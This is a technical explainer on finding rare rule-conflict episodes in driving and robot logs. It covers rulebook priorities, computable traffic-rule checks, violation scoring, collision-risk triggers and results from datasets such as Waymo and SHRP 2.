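# Finding Rare Rule-Conflict Episodes in Driving and Robot Demonstration Logs

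## What a rule-conflict episode is and why people look for them

A rule-conflict episode is a short stretch of recorded driving or robot activity, usually 10 to 60 seconds, in which no available action would have satisfied every rule that applied. The recording shows which rule the driver or robot broke. Researchers look for these episodes in logs (time-stamped recordings of a vehicle's or robot's movements, surroundings and control inputs) because they are evidence of how people rank rules. They are hard to find because most driving involves no such choice, and most rule violations in a log had a lawful alternative.

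On a street with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line, a double-parked delivery truck blocks one lane. The driver behind it can wait or cross the line to go round. Crossing breaks the rule about the line, but waiting long enough breaks a progress rule, which is a requirement to keep moving towards the destination or not to obstruct others. Here, "rule" means any requirement on behaviour that one can check against a log, whether it comes from law, custom or safety practice.

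### Violation, near-collision, rarity and conflict

Small changes to this street scene separate four things that are easy to confuse. If the truck leaves enough room to pass inside the lane and the driver crosses the line anyway, that is only a rule violation. The truck driver's parking is probably another. The drone system in *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) flagged any vehicle that stood in a restricted area for more than 10 seconds. This is a reasonable way to catch double parking, but it doesn't show whether the driver had anywhere else to stop.

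If a pedestrian steps out from behind the truck and a driver creeping past inside the lane has to brake hard, road-safety researchers call the near-collision a "traffic conflict". The term often causes confusion. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) points out that early definitions of traffic conflict concerned potential collisions. The braking driver nearly had a collision but kept every rule, while a driver who crosses the line on an empty street breaks a rule with no one to collide with.

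A search for unusual images would probably find a truck carrying a carousel horse, which is a rare sight but doesn't change any driver's options. A plain white van that fills the lane looks ordinary, yet it may leave the driver behind it with no way to follow all the rules.

That last case is a genuine rule conflict, in which no available action satisfies every applicable rule, even after allowing for written exceptions. Such a conflict always leads to a violation, but not every recorded violation that looks forced comes from one. The conflict is only apparent if the driver had a compliant alternative, if a written exception covered the manoeuvre, or if the sensors got the positions wrong.

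The categories can overlap. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. This was a near-collision, an unusual scene and, according to the paper, a conflict between avoiding the rider and staying in the lane. In the second example, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which the paper treats as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. This example is less convincing because driving slowly through the water might have satisfied both.

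Whether an episode is a rule conflict often depends on the rule's written exceptions. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* lists carpool-lane entrances, signs that direct traffic to the other side, and certain left turns and U-turns as exceptions to the rule against crossing double solid yellow lines. It doesn't list passing a double-parked truck. Rule 129 of the British Highway Code, reproduced in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary and if the road is clear. So the same recording of a car blocked by a double-parked truck can be a rule conflict in California but not in Britain.

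The progress rule needs to be defined as carefully as the rule about the line. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, includes a duty to avoid behaviour likely to obstruct traffic, but a driver stuck behind a truck could fairly argue that the truck is causing the obstruction. Without a progress rule, or with one that allows a ten-minute delay, the conflict disappears because the driver can lawfully wait.

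Whether a situation counts as a genuine rule conflict also depends on where the episode starts. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car overtaking a long truck approaches a no-overtaking sign with too little room to finish the manoeuvre or drop back. It can no longer comply, though it could have before it pulled out.

Rakow and colleagues also use a formal model that separates actual conflicts from believed ones, in which a joint solution exists but the agent does not see it. A driver who wrongly thinks the gap beside the truck is too narrow faces a believed conflict. The driver's choice may well express a real priority, but in a log of positions it appears only as a needless violation.

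### Rulebooks and partial priority

Stating which rule gave way to which requires a notation for priorities. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the company nuTonomy developed the common one for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In it, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome keeps the rule and higher for worse breaches. A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

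One of their examples is close to the truck scene. A car meets an obstacle in its lane, and three of the rules concern being blocked, crossing the lane boundary and keeping clear of the obstacle. The blockage rule outranks the other two, which have no ranking between them. With simple yes-or-no scores, three of the car's options look like this:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses boundary | Too close to obstacle |
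|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: cross the boundary and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row contains a 1, so if these are all the options, the conflict is genuine. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Option c does worse than a on the boundary but better on blockage, which ranks higher, so c beats a. Option b also beats a, because it does better on at least one rule and worse on none. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c, because each does worse than the other on one rule without doing better on a higher-ranked one.

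Censi and colleagues count this missing ranking as a merit, since it leaves engineers free where nobody has a firm view. Someone with driving logs can use drivers' choices between b and c to fill it in. A single total score would hide the gap. Chang and colleagues draw a rulebook as a graph with arrows from higher to lower rules, and also define an "error value" that gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Here the weights would be 4, 1 and 1, so options b and c would both score 1. That tie would mean the two options are equally bad, when in fact no one has decided how they compare.

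Engineers write down different priorities for driving rules. In an example they present as simplified, Censi and colleagues rank getting past an obstacle above lane keeping. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* ranks three rules and puts the one that mainly serves traffic efficiency last, below the ban on overtaking.

Experts also disagree. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts a scene much like the one with the truck. An automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Only one expert, the one with a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake despite the marking, and one noted that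 British law would allow this if the cyclist was slow enough. The experts were giving opinions about a video clip, whereas logs show what people do when they are the ones delayed.

### Three logical forms

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) builds on Ross (1958) to define three ways rules can conflict. These types differ in how the behaviours under the two rules overlap, which affects how likely a search is to find a genuine case.

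In a **direct conflict**, two rules apply to the same behaviour in the same circumstances and contradict each other. For example, a red light forbids a driver to enter a junction while a police officer waves the driver in. Traffic law already settles most such cases. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an officer's instructions take precedence over lights, signs and markings, and lights take precedence over priority signs. A driver who follows the officer therefore breaks no rule, and the conflict is only apparent. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about combined traffic rules, uses a similar ranking to determine its correct answers, with pedestrians' lives at the top and road markings below signs.

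In an **indirect conflict**, one behaviour is a special case of the other. For example, one rule forbids crossing a solid line, while another permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores such exceptions next to the base rule, so that a monitor can distinguish justified crossings from unjustified ones. Some pairs of this kind only look like conflicts. Olson and colleagues show that a general duty does not make each particular way of fulfilling it obligatory. If a driver must make way for an ambulance and pulling into the bus bay is optional, the two rules are compatible, because the driver could pull over somewhere else.

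In an **intersecting conflict**, the behaviours overlap, but neither contains the other. The truck scene is an example. A driver can usually make progress without crossing a solid line, but here the truck blocks every other way forward. Reading the two rules would not reveal this conflict, because it depends on the width of the lane and the position of the truck.

A useful definition of a rule conflict has to mention what is physically possible. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) say that two things conflict when each is obligatory but they are not possible together, or O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ). Log searches mainly look for intersecting conflicts, since most of the others could be found by reading the traffic code.

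### Why only conflicts reveal priorities

A driver who can keep both rules reveals nothing about their ranking. Four logged choices, with the solid line and the progress rule as the only two rules, make the point:

| Situation | Option that keeps both rules | Choice | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane empty | Drive on | Drives on | Nothing; either ranking predicts it |
| 2. Truck leaves room in the lane | Pass inside the lane | Passes inside the lane | Nothing, for the same reason |
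| 3. Truck leaves room in the lane | Pass inside the lane | Crosses the line | A violation that neither ranking explains |
| 4. Truck fills the lane | None | Crosses the line | Progress ranked above the line |

Only the fourth choice is evidence about the ranking. The third looks the same in an analysis that records the crossing but not the gap. Anyone who counts both as evidence will conclude that drivers care little about solid lines, when some of those drivers were just careless.

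Kasenberg and Scheutz gave an early statement of the problem, using a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They wrote four norms in temporal logic, a notation that can express conditions such as "always" and "until", and gave each a weight by hand: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury. The robot may suspend a norm at any time step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and it picks the plan with the lowest expected penalty. When there is broken glass on the floor and the robot can't warn the human, it vacuums the glass, because the resulting damage carries a penalty of 200, while leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 5,001.

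In another scenario the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. The robot interrupts the call and then leaves the glass there for good, because the total penalty is about 104, lower than the penalty for vacuuming damage. Nearly all of the 104 comes from the floor staying dirty forever, at 1 per step, with each later step discounted by a factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.996, the penalty for the dirty floor would be about 250, more than for vacuuming damage, and the robot's choice would change. Weights let many small breaches outweigh a large one, which a strict priority order does not allow.

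Setting weights by hand assumes the answer that a log search is meant to find. A companion paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), instead estimates the weights from behaviour in situations where the norms conflict. In its test, an agent on a nine-cell grid was meant to reach a good cell, but a bad cell lay on the direct route. The agent's behaviour changed only at certain ratios of the weight on avoiding the bad cell to the other weight. Below about 1.82 it went straight through, between 1.82 and 9.5 it took a detour, between 9.5 and 14 it took a more cautious detour, and above 14 it gave up on the good cell. Given ten short runs from each range, the algorithm recovered weights in the correct range every time, though for the highest range the resulting behaviour was wrong in some cells. It did not recover the exact weights; for example, it estimated 0.67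 and 0.33 for two norms whose true weights were both 0.5.

We should expect roughly the same from driving logs. Each conflict shows which side of some threshold the driver was on, so narrowing the range takes varied conflicts. Drivers also differ from one another, and the same driver can be inconsistent. The method in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) therefore looks for the priority order that best fits a set of choices, without assuming that any order fits them all. One driver crossing one line is weak evidence, so a search needs many genuine episodes.

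### What the logs record

Five kinds of log are in common use, and they differ in what a searcher can check.

| Kind of log | What it usually records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test fleets | Camera, laser and radar data, control inputs, the software's plan, the moments when a safety driver takes over | The safety driver's reasons, beyond a brief note |
| Robotaxi fleets | Similar sensor data, with no one at the wheel | Human priorities in the car's own choices, which follow its software |
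| Instrumented private cars | Speed, braking, position, video of the road and often of the driver | Precise positions of other road users, lane geometry |
| Drone recordings | Paths of all visible road users over one patch of road | Signal states, gestures, what each driver could see |
| Robot demonstrations | Joint and gripper positions, camera images, the operator's commands | House rules in force, the operator's reasons |

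Some of these gaps make compliance look like a violation. Without the state of the traffic light, nobody can tell a driver who ran a red from one who had a green. An officer's wave may be clear in the original video but lost when engineers reduce the scene to moving boxes, so the log shows only a car entering a junction on red. Almost no logs record intentions, so they can't show whether a driver who sits behind the truck for a minute is respecting the line or waiting for a passenger.

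Causes are also hard to identify. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* reports that double parking raised peak-hour delays by 11 to 18 per cent, but adds that signal timing, pedestrian flow or chance could also have contributed. A searcher faces the same difficulty in a single episode when trying to show that a truck, and not a red light further on, held a driver up.

The work therefore goes in stages. A searcher first collects candidates, which are flagged but unconfirmed episodes, by scoring rule violations, filtering for collision risk, searching by description or similarity, or starting from human interventions. The searcher then tests whether a compliant action was available. People judge the remaining episodes, and the searcher estimates what the search missed and how that skews the sample. Calculating the yield, the number of confirmed episodes per mile, hour or demonstration,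 makes sense only after these steps.

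## Scoring a log for rule violations

The most direct way to collect candidates is to write each rule as a computer check, run them all over the whole log, and keep the stretches where someone broke a rule. Most of the work is deciding which rules to include, when each one applies, and how large a breach must be to count.

### From a written rule to a check

For this kind of search, it makes sense to choose rules in pairs that can conflict, such as a lane-marking rule and a progress rule, because a rule missing from the set can never be identified as the reason for breaking another. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes an example from German motorway law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but drivers must also let others merge one by one where a lane ends, and the law makes neither rule an exception to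 the other. The paper's checks include merging in turn but not right of way, so they flag a driver who insists on the right of way only as a violator.

Esterle and colleagues turn a legal text into a check in three steps. First, they split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). Next, they negate every written exception and add it to the premise. Finally, they break both parts into conditions that a computer can evaluate from positions and a map.

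The ban on overtaking on the right applies when the driver is not in a diverging or acceleration lane, traffic is not dense, and the road is either a motorway or outside a built-up area. These conditions are the premise. The conclusion is that the driver does not move from behind another vehicle to in front of it along its right side. In temporal logic, the check is □(premise → conclusion), meaning that whenever the premise holds, the conclusion must hold too.

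Traffic law often doesn't give numerical thresholds. Esterle and colleagues found no legal threshold for dense traffic, so they counted traffic as dense when a vehicle had at least eight others within 20 m. German law also requires drivers to be "substantially" faster than the vehicle they overtake. A court had interpreted this as at least 10 km/h faster for lorries, and the researchers used the same figure for cars.

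Some checks also need the state of the traffic lights. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of Chinese junctions recorded by drone. Li, Fu and colleagues link each lane to its light and record a violation when a vehicle crosses the stop line on red. They detect wrong-way driving by comparing a vehicle's heading with the direction of the nearest lane. They also measure how much of a pedestrian's path lies outside the marked crossing.

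Each check should return one of three results: violated, satisfied or inactive. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the British Highway Code this way. Its check on giving way is inactive when nobody needs to cross, and it records a violation only if someone does and the car fails to start slowing down. The paper tests the checks only on simulator data, but the three-way split is just as useful for real logs. A search for conflicts has to separate "inactive" from "satisfied", which a count of violations does not, because a rule that did not apply cannot have conflicted with another.

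Whether a rule applies at a given moment may also depend on what the driver could see. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) applies a rule about pedestrians or parked cars only once the car's sensors detect one, which in its simulations means within 20 m. Drone recordings need a similar limit, since a drone may film a pedestrian whom a van hid from the driver.

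The choice of threshold can determine whether the same driving counts as a violation. Li and colleagues count a red-light violation at the stop line. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) counts one whenever a car moves faster than 1 m/s within 15 m of a red light. Under that definition, a driver who brakes gently to a stop at the line commits a violation while approaching it.

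The required following distance also varies between papers. Esterle and colleagues calculate the gap a driver needs to stop safely, allowing one second for reaction time. They found many more violations than an earlier study and attribute this to the reaction time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance a car covers in three seconds, while Hajieghrary and colleagues require 2.5 seconds.

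One option is to set thresholds from driving data, as *Traffic Rule Checking and Validation* (Stewart, 2024) does for junction rules such as stopping at a stop sign. This keeps thresholds realistic, but it can be circular. Setting a threshold that 95 per cent of drivers meet, for example, fixes the violation rate at 5 per cent in advance.

### Scores for a moment, an object and a whole trajectory

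Xiao and colleagues give every rule three violation scores, each from 0 (kept) to 1. The instantaneous score covers one moment and one object, such as the vehicle ahead. The per-object score combines that object's instantaneous scores over time, and the total score combines the per-object scores. Combining can mean taking the maximum, adding up, integrating over time or using some other norm.

The three-second rule makes a simple example. Bogdoll and colleagues divide the actual gap by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, so that 1 means full compliance. Subtracting from 1 turns this into a violation score:

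violation = max(0, 1 − gap ÷ three-second distance)

Suppose a driver travels at a steady 10 m/s and so needs a gap of 30 m. The car ahead turns off after three seconds, leaving the driver behind a van.

| Second | Vehicle ahead | Gap | Instantaneous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | 33 m | 0 |
| 2 | Car | 27 m | 0.1 |
| 3 | Car | 21 m | 0.3 |
| 4 | Van | 24 m | 0.2 |
| 5 | Van | 30 m | 0 |

If we take maximums, the car scores 0.3, the van scores 0.2, and the total is 0.3. If we instead average each object's score over the five seconds and add the results, the car scores 0.08, the van scores 0.04, and the total is 0.12.

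If these five seconds belong to a 60-second episode with no other breach, the maximum is still 0.3, but the averaged total drops to 0.01. A forced choice may last only a second or two, so the maximum is better for finding candidates. One bad frame can produce a high maximum, but requiring the breach to last for several frames removes most of these errors.

Scores also separate small breaches from large ones, which a yes-or-no check would treat as equal. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulated scenes, a parked car takes up part of the lane while another car drives alongside. Their method's trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.539, while a hand-drawn trajectory broke the same rule with a score of 0.682.

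However, scores for different rules are not comparable. On Bogdoll and colleagues' scales, driving at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and leaving a following gap that is 17 per cent too short both give a violation score of about 0.17, but nothing suggests that they are equally bad.

### Searching for a broken rule with an active rival

A high violation score shows only that someone broke a rule. A better query looks for moments when a driver broke one rule while a competing rule applied and the driver kept it. Hajieghrary and colleagues record what this query needs. For each of 25 rules and each time step, their software stores whether the rule applies and whether the car breaks it. They built this to compare planners (the software that chooses a car's path), but the same two flags work for a conflict search:

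A applies and is broken, while B applies and is not broken

With 25 rules there are 600 ways to choose A and B. Most are pointless, such as a limit on jerky braking against a rule about bike lanes, so it is better to choose the pairs by hand. For a solid line and a progress rule, the query should work like this:

| Recording | Solid-line rule | Progress rule | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver cuts a bend on an empty road | Broken | Inactive | No |
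| Truck fills the lane, driver crosses the line | Broken | Active, kept | Yes |
| Truck leaves room, driver crosses anyway | Broken | Active, kept | Yes, wrongly |
| Truck fills the lane, driver waits | Active, kept | Broken | Yes, if the query runs both ways |
| Driver waits at a red light | Active, kept | Inactive | No |

The progress rule should apply only when something other than a signal or an ordinary queue is blocking the car's way. If it applied whenever a car was on the road, every line crossing would become a candidate rule conflict, including those by drivers cutting a bend.

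Hajieghrary and colleagues use a much broader progress rule, which a car breaks whenever it averages less than 0.5 m/s over two seconds, excluding the first five seconds. The human drivers in their recordings broke it on 35 per cent of time steps, presumably mostly while waiting at lights or in queues. A search for drivers who gave up progress to keep another rule would return little besides these waits.

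The query wrongly flags the driver who had room to pass, so its results still need the later test for a compliant alternative.

Running the query in both directions finds drivers who waited as well as those who crossed the marking. A search for crossings alone would make it seem that every driver ranks progress above the marking.

The query should also run on time steps, not on whole episodes. If a driver waits behind the truck for 30 seconds and then crosses, the total scores for the episode show both rules broken and none kept. At the moment of crossing, though, the car is making progress again, so the query finds the conflict.

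Standard data cleaning can delete the best cases. Bogdoll and colleagues drop vehicles slower than 5 km/h, and Li and colleagues remove objects that stay still for a long time. Both steps make sense for their purposes because they remove parked cars, but they could also remove a driver stuck behind a truck, or the truck itself.

In SinD 2.0, Li and colleagues also labelled 21,610 stretches in which the free space ahead of a vehicle stayed short for several consecutive frames. These labels could improve the order in which people review candidates, because a solid-line crossing during one of these stretches is more likely to involve a blocked lane than a crossing with open road ahead.

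### What scoring finds in real logs

Esterle and colleagues were among the first to check recorded human driving against a set of formal traffic rules, using merging scenes from Germany and China. In both countries, about one lane change in four left an unsafe gap to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China. About 1 per cent of vehicles in the German scene failed to merge in turn, compared with more than 2 per cent in the Chinese one. The rules came from German law, so some of the Chinese drivers counted as violators may not have broken any local rule.

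The lane-change result depends on the denominator. The rule applies only at the instant a vehicle crosses into another lane, so dividing violations by the length of the whole recording gives a rate near zero. Esterle and colleagues therefore also divided by the time the rule was active. They warn that a violation rate near 100 per cent probably means the check is wrong.

Two years later, Bogdoll and colleagues scored the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each from six American cities, sampling it once per second. Average compliance was 0.867 for the three-second following distance and 0.967 for the speed limit. Just over half of drivers kept the full distance throughout, and most of the others fell only slightly short, so the 0.867 average does not mean that 13 per cent of drivers followed too closely.

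Their speed figures exclude vehicles travelling at less than 80 per cent of the limit, all of which were obeying it. The distance scores also contain some errors. A small rise at the bottom of the scale came mostly from overlapping detections, which make vehicles appear to touch.

Human drivers do worse in Hajieghrary and colleagues' 150 scenarios from the same dataset, complying with the following-distance rule on 86 per cent of time steps and with a sideways-clearance rule on only 55 per cent. The clearance rule requires 1.25 m from any object, and such strict thresholds are a more likely cause of the low compliance than the paper's main explanation, which is that it divided by all time steps instead of only those where the rule applied. Including the other steps can only raise compliance.

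Sensor noise is easiest to see by applying the same checks to several datasets. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) did this for three datasets recorded by sensors on cars and one by drones. They cut the recordings into 11-second scenes and calculated the share of road users who passed each threshold. The ranges below cover the training and validation parts of each dataset.

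| Dataset | Recorded from | Crossed a solid line | Acceleration or braking beyond 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Cars | 0.15–0.16% | 9.5–9.6% |
| nuPlan | Cars | 0.88–1.76% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Argoverse 2 | Cars | 0.78–0.79% | 11.7% |
| DeepUrban | Drones | 0.04% | 0.00% |

Braking at 6 m/s² is an emergency stop, and one road user in ten would not plausibly make one within 11 seconds. Kurenkov and colleagues attribute the extreme values to noise, and they also found Lyft vehicles with speeds of almost 100 m/s. They calculate acceleration from positions recorded ten times a second. At that rate, an error of just over 3 cm in one position is enough to push the calculated acceleration past the threshold.

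Noise also affects the line crossings. The median distance over the line was 20 to 24 cm in the three car-based datasets, so a modest position error could make a tyre appear to be on the wrong side. Some Lyft vehicles appear more than 3 m over the line, probably because the recorded heading or size is wrong.

The training part of nuPlan has 12.9 million road users, so even 0.88 per cent is about 113,000 apparent crossings, far too many to review by hand.

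Busy junctions produce much higher rates. SinD 2.0 covers six of them in four Chinese cities, and Li and colleagues found 25,966 violations in 22.8 hours of recording, more than 1,100 an hour. At one site in Chongqing, the red-light running rate for motor vehicles was 18 per cent. At another site in the same city, 53 per cent crossed a solid line before the stop line. In Tianjin, 42 per cent of bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles ran the red light.

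These figures need checking against video. Li and colleagues say that their labels inherit errors in the map, the tracking and the links between lanes and traffic lights, and that they have not yet done a larger manual audit. If the software links one busy lane to the wrong light, it will label many lawful drivers as red-light runners.

None of these studies established how many violations were forced. But a driver can nearly always stop for a red light or drop back from the car ahead, so very few violations of those rules can come from a rule conflict. Habit, carelessness and noise are much better explanations. The number of violations is therefore not even a rough guide to the number of conflicts.

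Solid-line crossings are more promising because a blocked lane can force a vehicle to cross. But when more than half the vehicles at a junction cross the line, local habit, an awkward road layout or a map error is a more likely cause than double-parked trucks.

### Rules that depend on the logged path

Some rule sets contain requirements that have little to do with good driving. Two of Hajieghrary and colleagues' 25 rules measure how far a car strays from the path of the human driver in the recording. A car breaks the path-tracking rule if it is more than 2.4 m from where the human was at that moment. It breaks the route rule if it is more than 4 m away or its heading differs by more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). A replay of the human's drive always scores 100 per cent on both, however bad the driving was.

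Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how much this distorts a comparison. They ran their own planner in simulation on the 150 Waymo scenarios and compared its compliance with that of the human replay:

| Group of rules | Planner compared with human replay |
|---|---|
| 2 rules based on the logged path | −10.1 points |
| 16 safety and traffic rules | −0.04 points |
| 7 rules on comfort and similar matters | −0.75 points |
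| All 25, equally weighted | −1.04 points |

The two path rules account for 78 per cent of the overall gap. With all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32. With only the sixteen safety and traffic rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. Two other planners showed the same pattern, with deficits of 67 and 32 points on the path rules but only about 2 points on the safety and traffic rules.

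The average difference across the sixteen rules is tiny, but some individual rules differ more. The planner was 2 to 3 points worse at keeping to the speed limit and staying on the drivable surface, and 2.6 points better at keeping its distance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from −1.07 to +0.52, so the planner could still be about a point worse overall.

Path-based rules would be even more harmful in a conflict search. In a human log, the path-tracking rule is always active and the driver always follows it. If the query above used it as the rival rule, every violation in the log would become a candidate.

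It would also make the later test for a compliant alternative less reliable. Suppose a driver carelessly crosses the line although the truck leaves plenty of room. The driver could have legally slowed down and passed inside the lane, but that would soon have put the car more than 2.4 m behind its logged position. The alternative would then break the path-tracking rule, and the crossing would be wrongly classified as forced.

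The remedy is to define the route from the map, for example as the sequence of roads the driver has to follow. The progress rule has a similar problem if the expected speed comes from the driver's own recording, because the driver will then rarely fall short of it. The speed of the surrounding traffic is a better reference, and Esterle and colleagues suggest it for the German rule against driving so slowly that you hold up others.

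## Filtering by collision risk and sudden manoeuvres

A searcher can also ignore the rules at first and look for moments when someone nearly crashed, braked hard or swerved. Road-safety researchers have used such methods since the 1970s. The methods rely on criticality metrics, which measure how close a situation came to a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. Some need only the car's own motion sensors, so they work on logs that don't record lane markings or traffic lights. But searching this way can miss a forced choice between rules if it involved no danger.

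### Five metrics in one encounter

Suppose an automated car approaches the double-parked truck at 10 m/s, with enough room to pass inside the lane. A pedestrian steps out from behind the truck, 15 m ahead. The car starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, reaches a deceleration of 5 m/s² half a second later, and also steers slightly away. The pedestrian is out of the car's path after 1.2 seconds. The car reaches the place where the pedestrian crossed after about 2 seconds, having slowed to 5 m/s.

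| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | distance ÷ closing speed | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 s when the pedestrian appears |
| Post-encroachment time | time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first leaves it | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 s |
| Required braking | closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)) | 10² ÷ (2 × (15 − 3)) = 4.2 m/s² |
| Jerk | change in acceleration ÷ time taken | −5 ÷ 0.5 = −10 m/s³ |
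| Yaw acceleration | change in turning rate ÷ time taken | 4°/s ÷ 0.2 s = 20°/s² |

Time to collision predicts how soon two road users would collide if both kept their current speeds, and it is undefined if they are not getting closer. Post-encroachment time is calculated from what actually happened. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and another entering it.

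The required-braking formula comes from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for an automated car. The result is very sensitive to that figure. A person who needed one second to react would have only 5 m left to stop and would have to brake at 10 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road.

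Jerk and yaw acceleration describe only the car's own movements. High values usually mean that the driver reacted to something, but they don't show what it was.

### From a metric to a list of episodes

A trigger is a threshold on a metric, often with a minimum duration. Software calculates the metric at every time step, marks the steps that pass the threshold, groups nearby marked steps, and cuts a clip around each group.

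The best-documented triggers come from the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which put cameras, radar and motion sensors in the cars of about 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, list the thresholds, including these:

| Trigger | Threshold | Minimum speed |
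|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.65 g (6.4 m/s²) at any single reading | None given |
| Braking on a freeway | 0.3 g at any single reading | None given |
| Jerk | Beyond −1.0 g per second, for 1 second | 5 m/s |
| Swerve | Yaw acceleration beyond 15°/s² one way and then the other, within 2 seconds | 5 m/s |
| Yaw rate | From 8°/s one way to 8°/s the other, within 0.75 seconds | 13.4 m/s |

None of these would catch the pedestrian encounter. The car brakes at only 0.51 g, its jerk exceeds the limit for half a second instead of the required full second, and it doesn't swing back sharply after steering away. A braking threshold of 0.5 g would catch it, along with many firm but ordinary stops. Hankey and colleagues accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer important events, and had people check the video of every flagged event.

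The amount of reviewing that choice requires varies a great deal between triggers. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) describes the earlier 100-Car study, in which about 20 thresholds produced more than 120,000 triggers and reviewers confirmed about 11,500 of them. Reviewers had to watch 2 false alarms for each valid braking or acceleration trigger, 5 for each valid forward time-to-collision trigger and 51 for each valid yaw-rate trigger. A single car, probably with faulty equipment, produced about 65,000 of the 86,000 yaw-rate triggers.

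Dropping the yaw-rate trigger would have saved a lot of viewing, but 17 per cent of the confirmed events had set off no other trigger. Sudweeks instead trained a classifier on the shape of the yaw-rate curve. It removed 42 per cent of the false alarms but kept only 81 per cent of the near-crashes.

The choice of metric can matter more than the threshold. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several metrics on pedestrians in simulated accident scenes. Time to collision had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.03, so it was nearly always right when it flagged a pedestrian but missed almost all the critical ones. Time to accident, which runs from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, had the opposite problem, with a precision of 0.09 and a recall of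 0.97. Part of the difference probably comes from a cautious definition of "critical", which can include pedestrians who could reach the car's path but aren't heading for it.

Loose thresholds also let in sensor errors. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, tracking software reported a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds, with a time to collision between 3 and 7 seconds. This error would be flagged with a 5-second threshold but not a 1.5-second one. For comparison, *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) reports a median time to collision of 14.3 seconds when one car is closing on another in routine traffic. The number of braking events in the same data changed with both the threshold and the minimum duration, so a count of "hard braking events" means little unless both are stated.

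### Near-crashes in SHRP 2

In SHRP 2, algorithms flagged harsh acceleration, swerves and activations of safety systems, and trained reviewers then watched the video to decide whether a crash or near-crash had occurred. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 7,000 verified near-crashes in 34.5 million miles, or one every 4,900 miles. Hankey and colleagues had counted 2,705 in 2016. These totals depend on how much searching people have done as well as on how people drive.

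To count as a near-crash, an event had to require a rapid evasive manoeuvre, involve no contact or road departure, and not be premeditated. The last condition can exclude the rule conflicts that a search is meant to find. Deliberately crossing the line is premeditated, so reviewers would reject the clip even if a trigger had flagged it. The clip would count only if something unexpected then happened, such as a cyclist appearing from behind the truck.

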